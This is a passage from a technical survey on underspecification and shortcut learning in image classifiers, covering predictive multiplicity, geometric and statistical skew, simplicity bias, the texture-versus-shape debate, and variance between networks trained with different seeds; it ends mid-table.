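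Distinctness can't be judged on the training distribution alone, though. All the solutions in the collinear example make identical predictions there. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, give a definition that handles both cases. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every measure of performance used to select them, but far apart on some other measure that matters:

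difference in each selection measure ≤ its tolerance

difference in the other measure > its tolerance

Reordered copies compute the same function, so they score the same on every measure of it. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same held-out error, but their errors differ greatly once x₂ is independent. For a CNN, the measure that reveals such a difference usually comes from a stress test, which evaluates a required behaviour that the held-out test set does not check.

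Two networks with the same accuracy may also make different mistakes. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it can occur on the training distribution itself. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. The label is positive where exactly one of the two inputs is 1 and negative at the other two corners. No straight line separates the labels, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers do this, each misclassifying a different corner. All four have an error of 25%, but any two disagree on half the points, and every point gets different labels from some pair of classifiers.

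Marx and colleagues define two measures of the problem. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if another classifier from the near-optimal set replaced the chosen one. Ambiguity is the share of points on which at least one classifier in the set disagrees with the chosen one. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. On the COMPAS dataset, which concerns whether criminal defendants reoffend, they found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed the prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within that tolerance gave a different prediction from the best one.

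Accuracy limits this kind of disagreement. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error of the best classifier) + ε

Two CNNs with a true error of 5% each can therefore disagree on at most 10% of new images from the training distribution. The bound does not apply to images from other distributions. In the collinear example, the error is zero, so predictive multiplicity on the training distribution is also zero, but the solutions make different predictions once the inputs are no longer collinear. The accuracy gains of the 2010s came from larger model classes, and many of the resulting networks relied on image features that people ignore or cannot see. D'Amour notes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that one might instead have expected better accuracy to force models to resemble the process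 that produced the data.

### Structural failure and misspecification

Some failures under distribution shift would remain even if training always returned the same network. D'Amour and colleagues cite a CNN for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn beside suspicious lesions. A mark may reflect information that the photograph lacks, such as how the lesion felt or how fast it had grown, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink. But the ink is missing if a clinic consults the network before anyone has marked the lesion. A feature that predicts the label in training but not in use is a shortcut feature, and a failure is structural when it arises because the most accurate predictor on the training distribution must use one.

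A small change to the earlier example shows the contrast. Let the label y have variance one, and let both inputs be noisy measurements of it:

x₁ = y + noise, x₂ = y + separate noise

with both noises of variance one. The input x₁ stands for the lesion and x₂ for the ink. The best linear predictor has weights (1/3, 1/3) and an error of 0.33. Using x₁ alone, the best weight is 1/2 and the error 0.5. If x₂ loses its connection with the label but keeps its variance, the error of the predictor with both inputs rises to 0.78, while the other predictor's error stays at 0.5. An engineer who compares the two predictors on held-out data will choose the one that fails later. Training with another seed won't help, because there is only one best solution and it uses the ink.

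The same ink marks would create underspecification instead if doctors drew them based only on features visible in the photograph. A network could then reach the same accuracy with or without using the ink, and whether it used the ink might vary between runs. To tell which case applies, we need to know how the marks came about as well as what the images contain. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable limit in healthcare, where biases in the measured features can lead every near-optimal model to rate some qualified people as inherently risky, so searching among those models for a fairer one won't help these people.

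Misspecification is a separate fault, in which the model class does not contain the true relationship. If y = x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best straight line is x − 1/6. It has a mean squared error of only 0.006 on that interval, but predicts 2.8 instead of 9 at x = 3. With enough data, every analyst who fits a line will get this one, so the model is misspecified but not underspecified. The square with 25 points at each corner has both faults, since no linear classifier gets all four corners right and four are equally good.

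For the reverse case, D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic model and assume that it is exactly right, which rules out misspecification. In this model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The number infected, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = (βS/N − 1/D) × I

where S is the number still susceptible, N the whole population, β the rate of transmission, and D the average duration of infection. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this difference well, but say very little about β and D separately.

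If infections grow by 20% a day, the illness could last D = 5 days with a transmission rate of β = 0.4, or D = 20 days with β = 0.25. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, so the two pairs forecast peaks of 15% and 48%, although their curves almost coincide in the first weeks. A fitting procedure that starts from a guess will return a pair that depends on that guess. Medical records of how long patients stay ill would show which pair is right, because they measure D directly. More precise counts from the same early weeks would help much less.

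### Whether underspecification is only distribution shift

In the collinear example, the arbitrary component adds error only when the input distribution changes. If Σ′ equals Σ, then vᵀΣ′v is zero and the component adds no error. A sceptic could conclude that underspecification is only another name for distribution shift, and that engineers already knew not to trust a network on images unlike its training images.

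D'Amour and colleagues reply that a mismatch between the two distributions would give identically trained predictors the same defects. Every least-squares line through the parabola fails at x = 3 in the same way, and every accurate lesion classifier has to use the ink. If networks that differ only in their seed have the same held-out error but diverge under the same shift, the shift can't explain the difference between them. They found this divergence in ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images and in networks for retinal and skin photographs. The shift reveals a difference that arose during training because the data didn't determine which solution each network would learn.

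If a failure is structural, the engineer must give up some accuracy on the training distribution to avoid it. If the problem is underspecified, the near-optimal set may already contain a network with the desired behaviour and the same held-out accuracy, but the engineer still has to find it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that performance on the training distribution cannot be used to select models for another distribution without further assumptions. In the collinear example, this is because every candidate has zero held-out error.

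Some harms occur without a distribution shift, because two networks with the same average error can differ widely on a rare kind of image. D'Amour and Heller mention that models with equal accuracy can differ in their disparities between social groups. The engineer required good performance for every group, but low average error does not guarantee it.

How much damage underspecification does depends on both the training procedure and the distribution shift. The same underspecified procedure can be harmless in one clinic and dangerous in another, so a claim that a network is underspecified is incomplete without the specific behaviour it refers to.

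If networks trained identically except for the seed behave differently, the procedure is underspecified with respect to that behaviour. If they all fail alike, the failure may be structural or may come from an inductive bias that the runs share. In the collinear example, gradient descent from zero returns (0.5, 0.5) in every run, with an error of 0.5 after the shift. The runs alone suggest a structural failure, although the weights (1, 0) fit the training distribution just as well and make no errors after the shift. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, so researchers can only sample the set, for instance by changing the seed, switching off units at random or perturbing the weights. A comparison of seeds leaves out networks that training never reaches, even if they would have behaved better.

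## Why training favours shortcut features

In the collinear example, gradient descent from zero gave both inputs the same weight in every run, although any split of the weight between them would have fitted the data. Training therefore has systematic biases as well as random variation, and these biases often favour a feature that later fails. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning, in which the network learns a rule that works on ordinary held-out tests but fails under other conditions.

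Geirhos and colleagues trained a small dense network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels, and testing it on held-out images with the same layout can't show which one it uses. This network had learned location, and it did no better than guessing once the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN's design would prevent it from taking this shortcut. This is true if the CNN averages its final maps over all positions, but such a network can still use the number of white pixels.

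### Shortcuts that the data force and shortcuts that they only allow

The ink marks beside skin lesions were a forced shortcut, because the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a simple case. The label y is +1 or −1, and two features each equal y plus independent normal noise. The core feature x_c keeps its relation to the label in use, but the shortcut x_s does not. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance:

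predicted label = sign( x_c/σ_c² + x_s/σ_s² )

As the noise in the core feature goes to zero, so does the shortcut's share of the score. Therefore, if an animal's shape always determines its label, a network can use the background as a shortcut but does not have to.

Networks use shortcuts even when the core feature is enough to predict the label. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues studied deliberately easy tasks, in which a linear boundary on the core feature separates the classes perfectly. The shortcut takes only two values, which depend on the label but are otherwise unrelated to the core feature.

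The simplest of these tasks is a puzzle. Let x_c = y, and let x_s equal y for 90% of the examples (the majority) and −y for the other 10% (the minority). A linear classifier gives the score w_c x_c + w_s x_s. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that put every training example at least 1 on the correct side of zero:

w_c + w_s ≥ 1 for the majority, and w_c − w_s ≥ 1 for the minority

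The solution, w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, ignores the shortcut even if the minority is a single example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, approaches this solution if it runs forever. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two ways in which real classifiers differ from the puzzle.

### Geometric skew

In real images, the core feature is not a single number, and some images are harder to fit than others. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They passed the images through a fixed random layer and fitted a max-margin classifier to its outputs. Fitting more training images required weights with a larger norm.

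It therefore takes a smaller norm to fit only the minority than to fit the whole training set. A classifier can save weight by using the shortcut for the majority and treating the minority as exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms geometric skew. Let w_all and w_min be the smallest core weights that fit all the examples and the minority alone. For a shortcut with values ±1, they prove that, apart from small corrections,

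1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_s ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

As the minority shrinks, the lower limit approaches 1. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the score by about 2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one.

A small example shows the saving. Take 100 images, 90 in the majority and 10 in the minority, with both classes equally common in each group. The core part of each image consists of a faint signal, 0.1y, which all images share, and a component of length 1 in a direction that no other image has. The faint signal is enough to label every image correctly. Three ways to give every training image a margin of at least 1 are:

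| Method | Weight on the shared core signal | Weight on the shortcut | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core signal only | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Shared core signal, plus memorization of individual images | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Both signals, plus memorization of individual images | 2.7 | 0.58 | 26.8 |

The last row is the max-margin classifier. On a new image, the memorized directions contribute nothing, the core signal contributes 0.27 towards the correct label, and the shortcut contributes 0.58 towards whichever label it indicates. The classifier therefore mislabels every new image on which the two disagree. Its error on the training distribution is 10%, although it fits the training set perfectly and a classifier using only the core signal would make no mistakes. With a 50/50 split, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. If the core signal were y instead of 0.1y,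 the shortcut's weight would be only 0.02. The shortcut contributes more than the core signal here because the core signal is faint compared with the details of individual images.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues argue informally that the same saving exists in ResNets. In one test, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images so that the line pattern matched the class in half the training images. Accuracy fell by at least about 10% when the pattern no longer matched the class.

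In another test, which had no visible shortcut, researchers tinted 99.9% of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. A ResNet trained on these photographs lost at least about 20% in accuracy when all the test images were green. The researchers suggest that the network used the difference between the blue and green channels. This difference is a copy of the picture at about nine-tenths strength in a blue-tinted photograph, but a negative in a green-tinted one. A rule based on the copy therefore fits nearly all the training images but goes wrong on the green-tinted ones. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training images were green.

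### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, gradient descent picks up the shortcut early in training and takes very long to make it unimportant. In the puzzle with x_c = y, Nagarajan and colleagues solve for the path of training exactly, using the exponential loss exp(−y × score), which behaves much like the logistic loss. Let p be the majority's share and t the training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from zero,

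w_c = ½ [ ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) ]

w_s = ½ [ ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) ]

For a 90/10 split, these formulas give:

| Training time t | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At the start, every example has the same loss. All the examples push the core weight up, with a total force of 1, while the majority and minority push the shortcut weight in opposite directions, with a net force of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The majority's losses then shrink faster, until the two groups' pushes balance at a shortcut weight of ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The shortcut weight never decreases, so its relative importance falls only because the core weight keeps growing, and this growth slows as the losses and their gradients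 shrink. For the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight to fall to 0.01, t would have to reach about 10⁴⁸.

In this example, the core weight is always larger than the shortcut weight, so the classifier still labels the minority examples correctly. But after training to t = 100, it would mislabel an example whose shortcut feature points to the wrong label and is four times as strong as in training.

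Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. To separate it from geometric skew, they made two copies of each image in a sample from CIFAR-10, one with a coloured line that matched the class and one with a line that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, because they add no new constraints. A ResNet trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the line than one trained on the balanced set. The sample had only 5,000 distinct images, so overall accuracy was low.

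The balance between the groups also interacts with the strength of each feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the features have strengths β_c and β_s and the shortcut agrees with the label on a share α of examples. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed where

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

With a 90/10 split, the shortcut has to be at least 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to meet this condition.

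### Simplicity bias

In Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks, both features need only a linear boundary, but in photographs the core feature is usually harder to compute than the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The paper then tests whether networks prefer the simpler of two features when both predict the label.

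In one experiment, each image was an MNIST digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Either half is nearly enough to determine the label, but a 0 and a 1 are much easier to tell apart than a car and a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image drawn at random, which removed that half's relation to the label.

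Shah and colleagues trained four CNNs, including a 50-layer ResNet, on images that each combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The CNNs reached 100% accuracy but relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the digits made their predictions random, while replacing the photographs had almost no effect. The CNNs could have learned to use the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

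The gradient of the cross-entropy loss may explain why a network that can classify images by a digit learns little about the cars and trucks they also contain. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that label. Once the digit has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth as large, so little remains to train filters for cars and trucks. If the digit didn't match the vehicle in a minority of images, some examples would keep a large gradient. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that these examples can overcome the simplicity bias in sufficiently capable models once the network has fitted the examples that agree with the shortcut.

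Networks can favour a simple feature even when more complex features predict the labels better. Shah and colleagues trained dense networks on synthetic data in which a simple feature predicted 95% of the labels and each of several complex features predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data from the training distribution. When trained on data without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%.

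Longer training does not seem to help when the simple feature is sufficient. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), which used the paired images of Shah and colleagues, accuracy on images from outside the training distribution did not improve late in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a linear shortcut inevitably dominates in a two-layer network when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The label in this model depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear boundary can express, and the shortcut competes with this feature and eventually suppresses it. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that finds networks that use the photographs in the same paired images, so the near-optimal set contains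 better networks that ordinary training does not find.

More data can weaken the preference for a shortcut if some examples contradict it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimise the combined length of a rule's description and the corrections it needs to reproduce the labels. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and agrees with the label 90% of the time, while an exact rule takes 10,000 bits. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the exact rule gives a shorter total once there are more than about 21,000 examples. In the paired images of Shah and colleagues, the digit needs no corrections, so adding more data of the same kind never favours the photograph.

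In tests on partly synthetic data, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to the next in the order the theory predicts. Their account also explains why a preference for simple functions, which Wilson credits for good generalization, can do harm. This preference favours rules that are simple to describe, and a rule about grass may be simpler to describe than a rule about cows.

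### Larger networks and minority groups

Larger CNNs usually have a lower average error, even after they fit the whole training set. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that error on minority groups can rise at the same time. They trained ResNets with ten layers to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blonde hair, which in the CelebA dataset is strongly associated with being female. They measured the error in each combination of hair colour and gender and recorded the highest, the worst-group error. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and a simulation:

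| Data | Model | Lowest worst-group error of the small models | Worst-group error of models that fit the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet | 25.6% | Over 60% for large ones |
| Waterbirds | Logistic regression on random features | 26.6% | At least 42.4% |
| Simulation | Logistic regression on random features | 28.5% | About 55% for the largest |

Only the CelebA row comes from CNNs that Sagawa and colleagues trained themselves. For Waterbirds, they computed the random features from the outputs of a fixed ResNet.

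All these models were trained with a reweighted loss, in which each group counts equally however few examples it has. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size. A small model cannot fit every example, so reweighting helps by making mistakes on the minority add more to the loss. A large model can reduce the loss on every example almost to zero, so the weights have little effect. For linear models, the max-margin solution is the same with or without the weights.

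Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples the model has to memorize. In the simulation, each of 3,000 examples has 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in 10% of examples. The average of the label measurements has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. A model that relies on this average has to memorize about 480 examples, while one that relies on the shortcut has to memorize only the 300 where the shortcut and label disagree. Each memorized example adds to the norm of the weights, so the solution with the smallest norm uses the shortcut. If the groups were equal in size, the shortcut would be wrong for 1,500 examples. With equal groups, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

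The core feature in this simulation is noisy, so the data are partly responsible for the model's reliance on the shortcut, unlike in the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues. The results on CelebA also qualify Feldman's case for memorization. The large ResNets correctly classified every blonde man in the training set but misclassified most new ones. Memorizing a rare example helps a network classify similar new examples only if it learns features that they share.

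### Texture against shape

For CNNs, the longest dispute about shortcuts concerns whether they recognize objects by texture or by shape. Geirhos and a different group of colleagues made the case for texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They then asked people and CNNs to name the object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

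shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the percentage of shape choices among answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that chose the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20 would have a shape bias of 25%. People mostly chose the shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet leaned towards the texture.

Locality is one property of CNNs that might contribute to shortcut learning. After k layers of 3×3 filters, with no pooling or skipped positions, each output depends on a window only 2k + 1 pixels wide, or 33 pixels after 16 layers. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a ResNet variant that classifies images using only 33-pixel windows and ignores how the windows are arranged. The correct label was among its top five predictions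 for 87.6% of images. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet using local features, with little need to learn overall shape.

Pooling may add to the preference for texture. ResNets average each final feature map over all positions. On a 7×7 map, a response to texture at 25 positions contributes 25 times as much to the average as an equally strong response to part of an outline at one position. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) therefore tries to increase shape bias by spreading out the positions that max pooling compares.

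Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the experiment and its conclusion. They make three objections to the conflicting images:

- The "texture" often includes colour and recognizable parts of objects. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also found texture cues that contain shape.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that averages over positions receives more of it.
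- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They also point out that preferring one cue in a conflict doesn't mean depending on it in ordinary images. So they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives the accuracy that remained as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

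| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

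Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. But the results for shape and texture aren't directly comparable, because the disruptions differed in strength. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and modern training often blanks out patches of images, which may have prepared those networks for similar damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these last two limitations.

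The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Each piece of the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel windows that Brendel and Bethge used fit inside a single piece. Shuffling the pieces therefore breaks up most local features of that size, whether we call them texture or local shape. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on shuffled images, which fits the original claim that CNNs can do without an object's overall outline.

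CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture. When local shape was removed, a ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after basic training and 62% after modern training. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hermann and others, which found that training objectives and data augmentation affect texture bias more than architecture does. However, EfficientNet kept 24% of its accuracy without local shape, which suggests that architecture may still matter. The older view that CNNs are texture-biased by nature remains common. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes traditional CNNs as biased towards texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both kinds of test. It compares nine ResNets of the same design, most with different training, on images with conflicting cues, and also examines the effect of shuffling patches.

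Which features a CNN uses also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, reducing texture hurt performance far more than it did with ordinary photographs. Texture helps distinguish a field from a residential area seen from above, so a network that relies on it may be using the right feature. On most of their medical datasets, removing colour substantially reduced performance.

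## How much identically trained networks differ

The preference for simple and strong features affects every training run alike, but the runs also differ by chance. Researchers measure these differences by training the same network many times with different random seeds.

### Fifty copies of an ImageNet classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger ResNet already trained on a separate set of 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. The BiT copies differ by slightly more than the seed because they used three kinds of initialization, with ten runs each.

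They then ran two stress tests. ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet validation images with artificial damage such as pixelation, here at the highest intensity. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across runs, in percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
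|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 runs typically differ by 4.5 standard deviations, which is about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. The size of the test set can't explain the spread on pixelated images, since sampling error on 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points at this accuracy.

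The spread on ObjectNet is small, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether it could be noise by comparing it with the spread that would arise if the same errors fell at random among the networks. Chance would rarely produce a spread as large as the one observed on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000 to three decimals for BiT), but the spread on the ordinary ImageNet images is unremarkable by this test (p = 0.203 and 0.474, respectively). So some seeds do produce networks that are better at ObjectNet, but these runs give no sign that the same is true for ImageNet.

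Individual predictions differ far more than average accuracies. Two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16.0% of the ImageNet validation images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Part of this rise comes from the choice of classes, because they already disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images from classes that ObjectNet covers. For BiT, the corresponding figures, in the same order, were 6.4%, 25.3% and 9.4%.

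The networks also share many mistakes. Two ResNet-50s trained with different seeds agree on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, but each labels only 25.9% correctly, so they must give the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images.

D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the networks that did best on ordinary images did best on the stress tests. The rank correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71). For the corrupted images, every interval included zero. An engineer who picked the ResNet-50 with the best validation score would therefore learn little about how it handles pixelated images.

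### Seeds that are lucky on one test set

A standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images could mean that some networks are slightly better than others, or only that some did well by chance on these test images. To find out which, Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length, and tested 60,000 untrained networks. The standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 0.56 points after 4 epochs to 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. The 64-epoch networks averaged 94.42%, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

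Some seeds gave an accuracy above 95%, which means over 10% fewer errors than average. Jordan tested whether high scores carried over to new images by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 and treating one half as a validation set. After 64 epochs, the top quarter of runs on the validation half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, compared with an advantage of about 0.27 points on the validation half if accuracies are normally distributed. The single best run on the validation half wasn't above average on the other half. After short training, however, each run's scores on the two halves were strongly correlated, so some of the undertrained networks were better than others.

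In the fully trained networks, whether a run misclassified one test image was nearly independent of whether it misclassified another. For example, 36.2% of the runs labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two events were independent, about 21.97% of runs would label both correctly. The actual figure was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

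### Separating test-set noise from real differences

Let eᵢ be 1 if a run mislabels test image i, and 0 otherwise. The test error is the average of the n values, so its variance between runs has two parts:

Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ over pairs i ≠ j of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The variances of the individual images contribute noise that averages out as the test set grows. The covariances do not average out. They are positive overall if a run that mislabels one image is more likely to mislabel others, which is what it means for one network to be worse than another. Jordan therefore subtracts the noise and rescales the remainder:

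distribution-wise variance ≈ (n/(n − 1)) × [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) ]

Distribution-wise variance is the variance between runs in true error. Jordan estimates it by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance in test scores, and proves that this estimate is correct on average over random test sets. For the 64-epoch networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors alone would give 0.145, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 in true error (Jordan reports 0.033). For the 4-epoch networks, the observed value was 0.56 and independent errors would give 0.22, which leaves 0.52. Well-trained networks thus differ by a few hundredths of a point in true accuracy, even though their test scores vary over more than a point.

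The formula √(R(1 − R)/m) for the noise of a test score gives 0.23 points for an error of 5.58% and 10,000 images, which is larger than the spread between runs. The formula describes a single network tested on a fresh sample of images, some harder than others. Here all runs use the same test images. Many of these are so easy that every run labels them correctly, so they add nothing to the variance between runs.

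Jordan also used the estimator to examine the learning rate, with 1,000 runs at each power of two from 2⁻¹⁰ to 4. A rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it to 1.0 raised the standard deviation of the test score only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest that does not make runs differ much in true accuracy.

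Data augmentation also reduced the variation. Removing augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance of the runs with less data. Combining the predictions of many networks also raised accuracy more without augmentation, to 91.2%, than with less data, to 89.8%. Jordan does not know how augmentation reduces the variance.

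### Predicting the spread from the error

For problems with two classes, Jordan derives the spread of test scores from the error alone. The derivation assumes that the training procedure satisfies class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues found to hold approximately in practice. This property means that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats.

Take an image to which a share q of runs gives the positive label. Under class-wise calibration, the correct label is positive with probability q, so a random run is wrong with probability

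q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now hold the image and its correct label fixed. The share of runs that get it wrong is either q or 1 − q, and in both cases the variance of eᵢ is q(1 − q), exactly half the probability of error above. Averaged over all images, the variance per image is therefore half the error. The noise in a test score is the average of n such variances divided by n, which gives

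Var(test error) ≈ error / (2n)

when the distribution-wise variance is small enough to ignore. For an error of 5% and 10,000 test images, the variance is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025, and the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.22 points. An engineer who changes one setting, trains once more and gains 0.2 points has little reason to credit the change.

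Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class problems, one for every way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It explained 99.6% of the variation in the measured spread. For k classes, the proof gives only a lower bound on the variance, error/(nk). In the ten-class experiment, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, about half of the 0.149 observed.

By the same calculation, two runs give the image above different labels with probability 2q(1 − q), so for a calibrated procedure the disagreement rate equals the error rate. Jiang and colleagues proved this for any number of classes. This equality holds well for the 14-layer ResNet in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, which had an error rate of 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. It holds much less well for the ResNet-50s of D'Amour and colleagues, which mislabelled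 24.1% of the ImageNet validation images but disagreed on only 16.0%. These networks share more mistakes than networks from a calibrated procedure would. Wrong or ambiguous test labels could cause this, and so could a bias shared by all the runs.

### Ordinary images and shifted images

Jordan repeated the variance study with 1,000 ResNets of 18 layers trained on ImageNet, which averaged 71.0% on the validation set. The observed standard deviation there was 0.118 points, but only 0.034 remained after removing the noise. The estimates for other sets of images were larger:

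| Test images | Standard deviation in true accuracy (points) |
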